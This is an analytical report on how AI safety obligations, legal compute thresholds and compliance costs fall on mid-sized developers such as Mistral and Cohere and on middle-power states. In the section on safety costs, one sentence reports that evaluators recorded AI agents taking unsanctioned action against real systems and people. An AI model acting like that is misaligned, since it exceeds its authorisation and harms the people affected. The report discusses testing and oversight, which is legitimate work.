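# How mid-sized AI developers and emerging economies respond to shared AI safety costs

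## Which developers are meant and what they are asked to pay for

Making advanced AI safer takes money and time. A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities before release has to hire people who can run the tests, pay for the computing, and delay the release until they finish. Governments, researchers and some AI companies have proposed going much further, with compulsory testing, outside evaluators with access to unreleased models, duties to report accidents and, in a public call of September 2026, slower development of the most advanced AI. Such proposals usually target the largest American laboratories. But smaller companies in France, Canada, India and elsewhere also train capable models, and their governments have their own rules, markets and ambitions. People disagree about whether these companies and governments should bear the same costs as the largest laboratories, lower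 costs or none.

The costs come from safety obligations, which are duties under a law or pledge to test, disclose, secure, report, delay or shut down a model to reduce serious harm.

### The developers

A frontier developer trains models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are clear examples. A mid-sized developer also trains its own general-purpose models, which can handle many kinds of task, but with far less money and computing power. An emerging-economy developer is a company or public project that trains models in a middle-income or developing country. Many emerging-economy developers are mid-sized or smaller, so the two groups overlap.

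Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, is valued at far less than Anthropic or OpenAI. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* announces a €3 billion funding round, the largest equity round any European technology company has completed, at a valuation of more than €21 billion. ITPro's *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round* puts Anthropic's valuation at $965 billion and OpenAI's at $852 billion, roughly 35 to 40 times Mistral's. Mistral's sales were running at an annual rate above $400 million in February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million*.

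The gap is smaller in results than in money. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Mistral trained its flagship on its own 10-megawatt cluster, which Pierre Stock, its vice president of science, called "a fraction of what all the competitors use". On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Large 4 scored 41%, against 60.9% for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

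Cohere, of Toronto, sells mainly to businesses and governments. It has more than 800 staff and expects a valuation of nearly C$36 billion once its current funding round closes, according to BetaKit's *Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E*. Inc. Russia reports that Cohere's recurring revenue for 2025 was $240 million and that its merger with the German developer Aleph Alpha still needs regulators' approval. The Canadian government is investing C$1.6 billion in Cohere's round in stages, and Luxembourg invested in Mistral's round. Some of the states that might impose safety costs on these companies therefore also own shares in them.

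Two other developers fit the definition less neatly. Black Forest Labs, in Freiburg, makes models for pictures, video and sound, and Black Forest Labs (2026) says that its latest, FLUX 3, can also be extended to predict actions for robots. It is a small firm, with a team of 100 and more than $450 million raised, according to Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026). Sakana AI, in Tokyo, has so far built mostly on other people's work. Its Fugu Ultra is a language model that splits a problem into parts, sends them to other companies' models and combines the answers, as Business Standard's *Japan's Sakana AI says Fugu Ultra matches Mythos on certain benchmarks* describes. The company plans to release its own foundation model, trained from scratch, in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Sakana AI Plans Sawara Foundation Model for 2027 Release* (2026). Until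 then, much of any safety testing behind Sakana's product is left to its suppliers.

South Korea has several developers of this size, and the state pays part of their costs. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a government programme in which domestic consortia compete for support. It also cites the Korean science ministry's count of notable models for 2025: 59 from the United States, 35 from China and eight from South Korea.

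The last column of the table matters for safety costs. A model is open-weight if its developer has published the trained parameters, so anyone can run or change it.

| Developer | Country | Rough size | Main model or family | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | France | Valuation above €21 billion | Mistral Large 4, 1 trillion parameters | Open |
| Cohere | Canada | Over 800 staff; planned valuation near C$36 billion | Command A+, 218 billion parameters | Open |
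| Black Forest Labs | Germany | 100 staff; $3.25 billion valuation in December 2025 | FLUX 3 | Open for a smaller version, FLUX 3 Image Klein |
| Sakana AI | Japan | Start-up founded in 2023 | Fugu Ultra | Access through an online interface |
| LG AI Research | South Korea | Research arm of a large conglomerate | EXAONE family | Several open |
| Sarvam | India | Start-up | Sarvam family, for Indian languages | Several open |
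| BharatGen | India | Publicly funded university consortium | Param family | Several open |
| Technology Innovation Institute (TII) | United Arab Emirates | Research institute of the Abu Dhabi government | Falcon family | Several open |
| DeepSeek | China | Private laboratory with roots in a hedge fund | V4 series | Open |
| Moonshot AI | China | Start-up | Kimi K3 | Open |

Models described as "open" come with different licence terms. Cohere released Command A+ under Apache 2.0, a standard licence with few conditions, according to The Decoder's *Cohere open-sources its strongest model yet*. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) announces a 5.6-billion-parameter model under the company's own licence. Sarvam and BharatGen are the developers in the table that are clearly from an emerging economy. LG and TII count only as mid-sized developers because their home countries, South Korea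 and the United Arab Emirates, are high-income.

### Why the Chinese firms are a boundary case

DeepSeek and Moonshot are hard to place in any such table because their models are strong. Brookings calls the best Chinese open-weight models near-frontier and says anyone can obtain them at very low marginal cost, which weakens the commercial case for building another general-purpose model elsewhere. Mistral reported that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 40% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, one point behind Mistral's Large 4.

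But Chinese developers seem closer to Mistral than to OpenAI in funding. Brookings cites an estimate of nearly $286 billion in private AI investment in the United States in 2025, compared with a reported $12.4 billion in China, but warns that the Chinese figure omits much state-directed funding. ITPro repeats a remark by Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, that the new funding round would give his company computing power "very comparable to what the Chinese labs have".

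China is a middle-income country by income per person but a great power by most other measures. A rule that assigns duties by capability would cover the leading Chinese firms, or come close to covering them. If duties depended on company revenue or national income, the same firms could ask for relief, and their competitors in Paris and Toronto would have good reason to object. The Chinese firms are therefore useful for comparison, but claims about "mid-sized developers" do not automatically apply to them.

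### The states behind them

In this report, a middle power is a state or bloc that hosts no frontier developer but has a market, regional influence or rules that matter to states that do. Scholars of international relations disagree on how to define the term, and have based it on material and military strength, regional influence, behaviour in international institutions or what states call themselves. Writers on AI have tended to mean the most advanced economies other than the United States and China.

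Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, drop the wealth test because it leaves out Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in their sample, and Brazil and Chile, which are legislating ahead of several G7 members. Their twenty jurisdictions all have to govern models built by foreign companies that they can neither license nor tax.

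The paper counts a jurisdiction as hosting a frontier developer if a developer headquartered there had, by 30 July 2026, trained a model using more computation than a threshold taken from Californian law. On outside estimates Mistral and Cohere had not, so the paper treats France and Canada as boundary cases. That status is fragile, since one sufficiently large training run in France would end it there. Britain is an odd member of the list because Google DeepMind has its head office in London. The country presumably qualifies because DeepMind's owner is American.

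Other writers define the group differently because they are asking different questions. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, prefers "technological swing states", meaning middle powers with both technical capacity and room to manoeuvre between Washington and Beijing. Her cases are South Korea, Singapore and India. She argues that because outsiders cannot easily verify what AI systems do, such states have an opening to certify, audit and translate between rival regimes. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) is more about control than brokerage, and recommends four ways to gain it: specialising in one part of the supply chain, aligning with a superpower, pooling sovereignty, or hedging by using AI from several countries. Tran's definition emphasises the leverage these states may have, while Schwab and colleagues' emphasises what they lack.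 Schwab and colleagues' definition suits a question about costs better because it covers poorer states as well as rich ones and does not assume that any of them can bargain.

### What safety costs consist of

The easiest cost to see is direct spending on tests, the staff to run them, and security against model theft. Some tests are cheap. Mistral, for example, used prompts from three existing benchmarks to measure how often Large 4 refuses malicious requests about hacking, and reports an average refusal rate of 96.6%. Testing what a model does when it can act on its own is harder. Schwab and colleagues mention that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people. Evaluators need sealed environments and specialist monitoring to run such tests without causing harm.

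Delay means a later release or slower progress rather than a direct expense. Mistral previewed Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October. Three weeks of additional training in between raised its Terminal-Bench score from 28% to 41%, from well behind the best Chinese open model to about level with it. If three weeks of training can improve a model that much, a developer required to hold back a finished model for three weeks can fall behind by a similar amount against competitors that face no such rule. Some proposals would deliberately delay some developers more than others. Pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in the most advanced models so that safety work can catch up, would give everyone behind the frontier time to close the gap, provided the slowdown didn't apply to them.

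Exposure is the cost of disclosure and inspection, such as publishing how a model was made, giving test results to a regulator or admitting inspectors to the site. Developers fear losing secrets to a competitor or a foreign government. Tran describes how governments and companies have come to treat disclosure of a model's design, training data or parameters as a security weakness. Open-weight developers have already published their models' parameters, but usually not the data and methods behind them. Mistral and Cohere also have a commercial concern. Both sell "sovereign" AI, systems that a customer can run and control without depending on a foreign supplier. An inspection regime run from Washington would undercut that pitch, though inspection by their own governments might not.

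Open weights also change which duties a developer can perform. A company that runs its model on its own servers can switch it off. Stock told Nolan that once the weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access". He meant this as a selling point, since customers in finance and manufacturing worry about losing their supplier, but it also means that a regulator can't have a dangerous model withdrawn. Open-weight developers therefore have to do nearly all the useful safety work before release, which delays the release.

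### Sharing the burden and sharing the power

Burden-sharing means dividing the costs of safety obligations among developers and states. For example, rich countries might pay for a testing laboratory that an Indian start-up could use for free. Power-sharing means dividing decisions over AI: who sets the rules, sees the test results and gets to use the models.

In June 2026, an American export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check nationality in real time, according to Brookings, so it suspended the models for everybody for nearly three weeks. Customers in allied countries lost access because of a decision their governments had no part in. An agreement that gave those governments a vote on such cut-offs would be an example of power-sharing.

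Burden-sharing is difficult because safety is partly a public good, a benefit that reaches people whether or not they helped to pay for it. Suppose ten developers each stand to lose from an AI disaster, and a $3 million testing programme would cut each one's expected loss by $1 million. The programme is worth $10 million to the group, but a developer that paid for it alone would spend $3 million for a $1 million benefit, so each would rather the others paid. The same problem arises whenever a measure costs more than it is worth to the developer paying for it but less than it is worth to the whole group.

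Safety is only partly a public good, because a developer keeps some of the benefit of its own spending. Mistral, for example, advertises its refusal rate as the highest it has measured among open models, presumably because buyers care. A frontier developer with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake may find testing worthwhile even if nobody else contributes, and smaller developers, knowing this, have a reason to wait. The frontier developer also has a reason to want them included, because if a smaller competitor publishes the weights of a model with the same dangerous ability, much of the money spent on containing that ability elsewhere is wasted. Smaller developers can answer that their models add little to the danger and that they should therefore pay little. This is probably true for some of them, but a developer that merely wanted others to pay would make the same argument.

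## How legal thresholds decide who pays

Legislators who want to spare developers whose models add little danger have to define those developers in advance, usually with a threshold. The law states a general duty, such as assessing and reducing serious risks, and applies it only to developers above a measurable line, so the cost falls on a few companies. The most common kind is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which duties apply. Regulators measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications.

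The European Union, California and South Korea all had a compute threshold in force in December 2026. They combine it with other tests in different ways, and a company of Mistral's size can fall under one of these laws but not the other two.

### Three laws

The EU's AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose models. Every provider must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The Commission's *General FAQ* puts the threshold for counting as a general-purpose model at about 10^23 FLOP of training compute, for models that generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters typically takes about that much compute. The Commission treats the figure as a guide, not an absolute rule.

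Providers of models with "systemic risk" have heavier duties. They must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The current text of *Article 51* (European Commission) places a model in this tier if it has "high impact capabilities", and presumes that it does once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, whatever its compute. According to the law firm Hannes Snellman, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition or of learning that it will. The provider can contest the presumption (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

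These duties have applied since August 2025. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The maximum fine is the higher of the two, which is hard on small firms. A developer with annual sales of €20 million could in principle be fined €15 million, three-quarters of its sales.

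California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). Any developer of such a model must publish a short report with each release that lists details such as the model's languages and intended uses. The developer must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

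California's heavier duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments, say how far outside evaluators took part, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use of their models. A July 2025 analysis by the Assembly's privacy committee says legislators added the revenue test to avoid over-burdening smaller start-ups. They first set it at $100 million. By September they had raised it to $500 million to answer the bill's opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), and had cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

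South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026) lists three conditions that a system must meet before the Act's safety duties apply: training compute of at least 10^26 floating-point operations, use of the most advanced AI technology, and a risk of broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights. Because all three are required, a system below the compute threshold is exempt from these safety duties however dangerous it is. The EU's tests are alternatives, so high capability is enough even without high compute. The Asia Business Daily traces the Korean threshold to an American national security memorandum.

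In January the Korean government believed that no model at home or abroad met the criteria, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. That is hard to reconcile with *SB 53 FAQs*, written while California's bill was still a draft, which names OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have trained models above the compute threshold. Either the government did not accept those estimates or it thought the models did not meet another condition. The answer matters little for now because the government promised at least a year without investigations or fines, except after deaths or grave rights violations, as ZDNet Korea's *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박…"AI 산업 진흥·신뢰 우선* (2026) reports. The duties still apply during that period.

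| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | Korea AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | More than 10^25 FLOP | More than 10^26 | At least 10^26 |
| Other tests | High capability can be enough alone | Revenue above $500 million brings heavier duties | Advanced technology and risk of grave harm also needed |
| Status, December 2026 | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force since 22 January 2026, with most penalties on hold |
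| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

### Estimating which side of the line a model is on

A simple formula gives a model's approximate training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text, usually short words or parts of words, on which a developer trains a model. For each token, every active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about twice as many operations, so the total is roughly six per parameter for each token. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes one of the Commission's own worked examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The guidelines put its training compute at 7.5 × 10^22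 FLOP, and the formula gives the same figure (6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion).

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so one with 105 billion parameters needs about 630 billion operations per token. Its training crosses 10^25 FLOP at about 16 trillion tokens and 10^26 at about 160 trillion. Many large models instead use a "mixture of experts", a network of many parts in which each token passes through only a few. Only the active parameters count in the formula, so a very large model can still take relatively little compute to train.

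| Illustrative model | Active parameters | Tokens to reach 10^25 | Tokens to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 105 billion parameters | 105 billion | 16 trillion | 160 trillion |
| Mixture of experts, 105 billion in total | 10 billion | 170 trillion | 1,700 trillion |
| Dense, 1 trillion parameters | 1 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 17 trillion |
| Mixture of experts, 1 trillion in total | 40 billion | 42 trillion | 420 trillion |

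A developer of Sarvam's size that trained a 105-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 12 trillion tokens would use about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. If it sold the model in Europe, that would be enough compute to trigger the EU's basic documentation duties, but the threshold for presuming systemic risk is about fourteen times higher.

Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters, but as the table shows, that number alone is little help in estimating its training compute. Another way to estimate it is from the hardware. In a second example from the guidelines, 370,000 hours of work by Nvidia's H100 chips come to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 1.8 × 10^18 per chip-hour. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, Mistral's 10-megawatt cluster could run about 7,000 H100s and perform roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP a day. It would pass 10^25 FLOP in about five weeks and 10^26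 in about eleven months. Newer chips do more work per watt, so both times could be much shorter.

By this rough estimate, a training run of two or three months on H100s would put a Mistral model above the EU line of 10^25 and below the Californian line of 10^26. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* lists an earlier model, Mistral Large 2, among those above 10^25. Schwab and colleagues, relying on outside estimates of compute, place both Mistral and Cohere below 10^26. It is less clear whether Cohere crosses the EU line. Its Command A+, with 218 billion parameters, would cross it at less than 8 trillion training tokens if it were dense, but would need many more if it is a mixture of experts.

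Of the three laws, probably only the EU's, which governs Mistral's home market, covers its largest models. If the estimates are right, Mistral has no obligations under California's or Korea's compute test, and the $500 million revenue threshold does not yet matter because it applies only to developers that have already passed 10^26 operations.

In the EU, a company that modifies another developer's model becomes a provider in its own right if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. A company can't get under a compute threshold by shrinking a big model, because the EU guidelines count the original model's compute towards a smaller version derived from it, according to Technology's Legal Edge.

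### Compute, revenue and capability compared

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology, when it reviews the law's definitions each year, to consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check the result.

A compute threshold gives good advance notice, because developers plan and pay for training runs beforehand. Compute is harder for outsiders to check, because developers often don't disclose their token counts, so Schwab and colleagues had to use estimates.

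The bigger problem with compute thresholds is that they stay fixed while chips get cheaper, so more developers can afford to cross them. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) counted only "a handful of companies" with systemic-risk models. By April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the EU threshold within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). *SB 53 FAQs* cites estimates that a training run at California's threshold costs in the high tens of millions of dollars. At the same prices, a run at the EU threshold costs less than $10 million, which many mid-sized developers can afford.

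Meanwhile, training gets more efficient, so a given ability needs less compute. If efficiency doubled every year, an ability that took 4 × 10^25 FLOP in one year would take 10^25 two years later and then fall below a 10^25 threshold. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists two other reasons a model's capability may not match its training compute: reinforcement learning and distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers. A threshold left unchanged therefore covers more and more unremarkable models and misses more of the efficient, capable ones. Raising it would exclude the unremarkable models but miss even more of the capable ones.

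Revenue is easy to audit and is a fair guide to who can afford a safety team, but it is a poor guide to danger. A laboratory with billions from investors and few customers would escape California's heavier duties even if it had the strongest model in the world. The test also counts affiliates' revenue, so a modest research group inside a large conglomerate, such as LG AI Research, would face those duties if it trained a model above 10^26 operations. Mistral's sales were already close to the revenue threshold in early 2026, so it may well be a "large" developer too by the time it trains such a model. Korea uses size tests for a different duty, appointing a local representative. Foreign AI companies need one if they have global revenue of 1 trillion won ($681 million), Korean sales of 10 billion won or a million daily users in the country. The companies that met these tests in January 2026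 were OpenAI and Google, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law on safe AI usage* (2026).

A capability threshold is closest to what the laws are meant to control, and it can catch an efficient model that a compute threshold would miss. It also stays useful longest, provided someone keeps updating the tests. But a developer learns the result only after paying for training, and it has to pay for testing to find out whether the law requires more. Small changes can also alter the result. For example, the last three weeks of training would have moved Large 4 from below to above a threshold of 35% on Terminal-Bench.

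The EU's combination of compute and capability looks the most sensible in principle. Compute gives an early warning, the Commission can add strong models that fall below the compute threshold, and providers can argue that a model is weaker than its compute would indicate. Mid-sized developers may find that argument awkward to make. Mistral advertises Large 4 as the best open model, and would have to tell the Commission that it is not among the most advanced models. It could still point out that Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored almost 20 points higher.

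### The dispute over "arbitrary thresholds"

Black Forest Labs has complained that "arbitrary thresholds" will chill open innovation. Korean companies object on similar grounds. In ZDNet Korea's *규제 사정권 밖이라지만"…AI 기본법 첫날, 책임 경계에 업계 '촉각'* (2026), one industry source said that a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOPs is not necessarily dangerous to society. The ministry answered that compute is one tool for anticipating risk, not an absolute standard. *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, calls compute thresholds a blunt obligation.

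The compute thresholds are arbitrary. Nothing about a model changes when its training compute reaches 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, and California set its own ten times higher for much the same purpose. A developer close to a threshold also has a reason to stop training early to stay below it.

Some developers of open models are exempt from part of the EU's documentation duties, but they lose that exemption when a model crosses the 10^25 line, as Arab48, an Arabic-language news site, explained in October 2026. The duties on copyright and training summaries apply on both sides of the line. Crossing it therefore brings new duties for any developer, but open-weight developers also lose an exemption. This is the best support for the claim about open innovation, though it is weaker support for Black Forest Labs itself unless the company trains at that scale. Its image models can fall under the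 EU's basic tier, but the systemic-risk line is a hundred times higher than the threshold for that tier.

Thresholds are usually defended as a way to exempt smaller firms. California's legislature wrote that it wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Without a threshold, either the same duties would apply to everyone or an official would decide case by case, and a small open developer would probably like either outcome less. This defense works well for California, where the compute threshold still excludes Mistral and Cohere. It is weaker for the EU, because its threshold dates from 2023 and now covers companies that nobody would call leaders of the field. California's exemption may not be permanent either, since the legislature noted that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risk and that it may then need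 further law.

The EU gives smaller firms a different kind of relief. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, lets small and medium-sized enterprises, and somewhat larger "small mid-caps", use a simplified form for technical documentation and scale their quality management to their size. According to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), both concessions concern high-risk systems, meaning AI for sensitive uses such as recruitment or credit scoring. They do not change the compute threshold for general-purpose models, and Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that the Omnibus did not delay the systemic-risk duties. Many mid-sized developers are also too big to qualify. The EU's limits are 250 staff for a medium-sized firm and 750 for a small mid-cap, along with financial ceilings.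 Cohere is over both staff limits, while Black Forest Labs might qualify if it sold a high-risk system.

Raising the threshold itself would help Mistral more. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pushed the Commission to raise it and ease the burden on local firms. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who has warned of catastrophic risks, also supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission can change the figure by a delegated act, without a new law. It listed a review among its 2026 priorities (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026), but the consolidated act still sets the threshold at 10^25.

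California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by 1 January 2027, and only the legislature can act on them. Some Korean lawmakers want to add a different trigger. A bill of 3 August 2026 would let the state designate high-risk models that threaten national security or public safety, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026).

If the EU raised its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, Mistral would probably leave the systemic-risk tier, along with every other developer whose largest model falls between the two thresholds. Some of those models might be unusually dangerous for their size, and the Commission would have to find them and designate them one at a time, with enough testing to justify each decision. Some of the cost of checking would therefore pass from developers to the public.

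## What safety duties cost developers of different sizes

Once a developer is above a legal threshold, most of its duties are the same whatever its size. A company with 800 staff has to write the same kind of risk report as one with 8,000, and both would spend about the same to build a test of whether a model can help with hacking. Other costs grow with the business. A developer that monitors its service for misuse has more activity to check as it gains customers, and probably more incidents to report.

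### The same bill at three sizes

Let F be the fixed cost of the duties in a year, R the developer's annual revenue, and v the part of the cost that grows with revenue, written as a fraction of revenue. The total cost is F + vR, and dividing by R gives:

cost as a share of revenue = F/R + v

All developers pay the same rate v, but F/R falls as revenue rises. The following example assumes that F is $10 million and leaves out v for now.

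| Annual revenue | Fixed cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.05% |
| $400 million (roughly Mistral's sales rate in early 2026) | 2.5% |
| $20 million | 50% |

The smallest firm's share is a thousand times the largest firm's. A v of 1% would bring the three totals to 1.05%, 3.5% and 51%. This would reduce the ratio to about 49 but would not help the smallest firm.

Publishing a model's weights moves some of the safety cost from v to the fixed part, F. The developer can't monitor copies that run on other people's machines, so it saves that expense. But it has to do more work before release because, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out, open-weight models largely lack safeguards at the point of use. That work adds to F, which burdens small firms most.

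Revenue often understates what young companies can afford, because many live on investors' money. For Mistral, $10 million is 2.5% of a year's sales but about 0.3% of its latest funding round. A developer with $20 million in sales can pay a $10 million bill if it has $500 million in the bank, but probably can't without such backing.

### Published estimates

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates the cost of the EU's rules for general-purpose models from staff time. The non-profit assumed that a developer would need five extra people for three months to evaluate a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, which comes to €362,500 at San Francisco salaries. It added about €101,000 for an outside evaluation and €360,000 for documentation and quality management, working partly from the Commission's figures for high-risk systems. It assumed that larger models take longer to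 test, so the total rises from about €820,000 at 10^24 FLOP to €1 million at 10^25 and €1.4 million at 10^26.

The Future Society calculated that these sums were 1.34% of the investment needed to build a model at the bottom of the range and 0.07% at the top. It called the costs negligible and recommended stricter duties. The sums look reasonable, but the percentages make them seem too small because the investment figure includes buying all the chips outright and a year of staff costs based on half of OpenAI's 2022 payroll. At 10^24 FLOP, staff make up €41 million of the €61 million total. A leaner company would spend far less on building the model, so the same compliance work would be a larger share of its investment. The Future Society also assumed that every affected company already had a red-teaming programme, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses, and counted the five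 evaluators as an addition to it. The estimate is based on a draft from the European Parliament, not the law that passed.

The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reached a similar figure by judgement. Developers can follow this EU code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Brundage thought that the duties for systemic-risk models would require a big company to add at most one programme manager, one lawyer and one engineer, provided it was already managing major risks. At The Future Society's salaries, these three people would cost roughly €0.6 million to €1.3 million a year. Brundage made an exception for the draft's target for engineering hours spent on drawing out a model's abilities during testing, which was 75% of the hours spent on the company's largest non-safety project. That target alone could cost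 more than all the paperwork, since by Brundage's estimate a company would have to nearly double its engineering staff or sharply cut its other work to meet it.

Both estimates start from a company with a mature safety programme. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the code's third draft with what leading companies already do or have promised to do. If a leading company already carries out a measure, the code adds little beyond documenting it, while a mid-sized developer that has never done it must pay the full cost of introducing it.

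Several better-known figures for the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act are not specific to general-purpose models. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 and add as much as 17% to development costs. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* cites a 2024 estimate from Germany's Federal Statistical Office of roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year for a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants. The EU code gives no figure.

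All of these cost estimates are uncertain. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable" and cites a Californian rule on risk assessments. The official estimate for the first year was 120 hours, but two language models, asked to act as compliance officers, projected 400 to 580, roughly three to five times as many. The models' projections aren't measurements either, but the gap suggests that any figure in this section may be imprecise.

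Tests for dangerous capabilities range from cheap to very expensive. Developers can run automated tests, ask experts to attack the model, or hold uplift trials, which measure how much the model helps people with a harmful task. Automated tests have the clearest prices, though these are mostly for tests of general ability rather than danger. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that running nine models on nine benchmarks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000, or about $4,400 a model. Agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so a reliable result requires repeated runs. Running every test eight times would cost about $36,000 a model.

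Harder tests cost more to run. *AutoformBench* (2026) records $125,606 for nine current models on a single mathematics benchmark, or about $14,000 each. Unsuccessful runs used 62% of the money, and more than half of the total went on problems that at most one model could solve. Tests for dangerous abilities are likely to be expensive for the same reason, because they also look for the limit of what a model can do. Stopping runs early saves money but makes the results worse. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that tests with modest computing limits understate what models can do on hacking tasks.

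There is only a rough estimate of what a full programme costs. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, puts thorough and timely testing of new capabilities at "perhaps on the order of millions of dollars per year". This figure is one of the largest in this section and the least well supported. It applies mainly to the frontier, since an ability becomes much cheaper to run soon after the first model reaches it. A mid-sized developer whose model matches last year's leaders can often reuse last year's tests at a lower price. The benchmark prices exclude uplift trials, which *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes as methodologically demanding because they need human subjects and have to capture how people adapt to the model's help.

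*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates the cost of outside audits at four levels of assurance, "with very high uncertainty". The lowest level would cost $300,000 to $600,000. At this level, auditors work for a few weeks, rely mostly on what the company tells them, and can catch obvious failures but not deliberate concealment. At the second level, auditors spend months checking evidence directly, which would cost about $1 million or more. The top two levels require continuous access and would cost several million dollars a year, though the third looks very difficult today and the fourth infeasible. The paper recommends the lowest level as a minimum for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced, which might mean companies within three months of the best systems. Even the lowest level would cost more than The Future Society's estimate of about €138,000 for an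 outside evaluation of a model at 10^25 FLOP, but that estimate assumes a mature market with routine procedures, which does not exist yet.

The cost of securing weights against theft depends on who might want to steal them. Under the code's second draft, developers that expected attacks by states were to prepare for "SL4", the fourth level on a common security scale. Brundage objected that smaller companies have no good way of knowing what to expect, and suggested matching protection to the cost of what an attacker would steal. Under this proposal, a model with a billion-dollar budget would eventually need the highest level, SL5, and a cheaper one would need proportionately less protection. Brundage doesn't estimate the cost of any of these levels, and The Future Society doesn't list them as a separate item. The cost is smaller for open-weight developers, who can stop paying to protect a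 model's weights once they publish them.

The table applies the estimates to the three revenues used above. It uses $2 million where a source gives only "millions" and $3 million where a source gives only "several million".

| Item | Estimate | At $20 billion | At $400 million | At $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU draft rules, one model at 10^25 FLOP | About €1 million | 0.006% | 0.3% | 6% |
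| General agent benchmarks, one model, eight runs | About $36,000 | Under 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| Thorough testing of new capabilities, per year | Millions of dollars | 0.01% | 0.5% | 10% |
| Outside audit, lowest level | $300,000–600,000 | 0.0015–0.003% | 0.08–0.15% | 1.5–3% |
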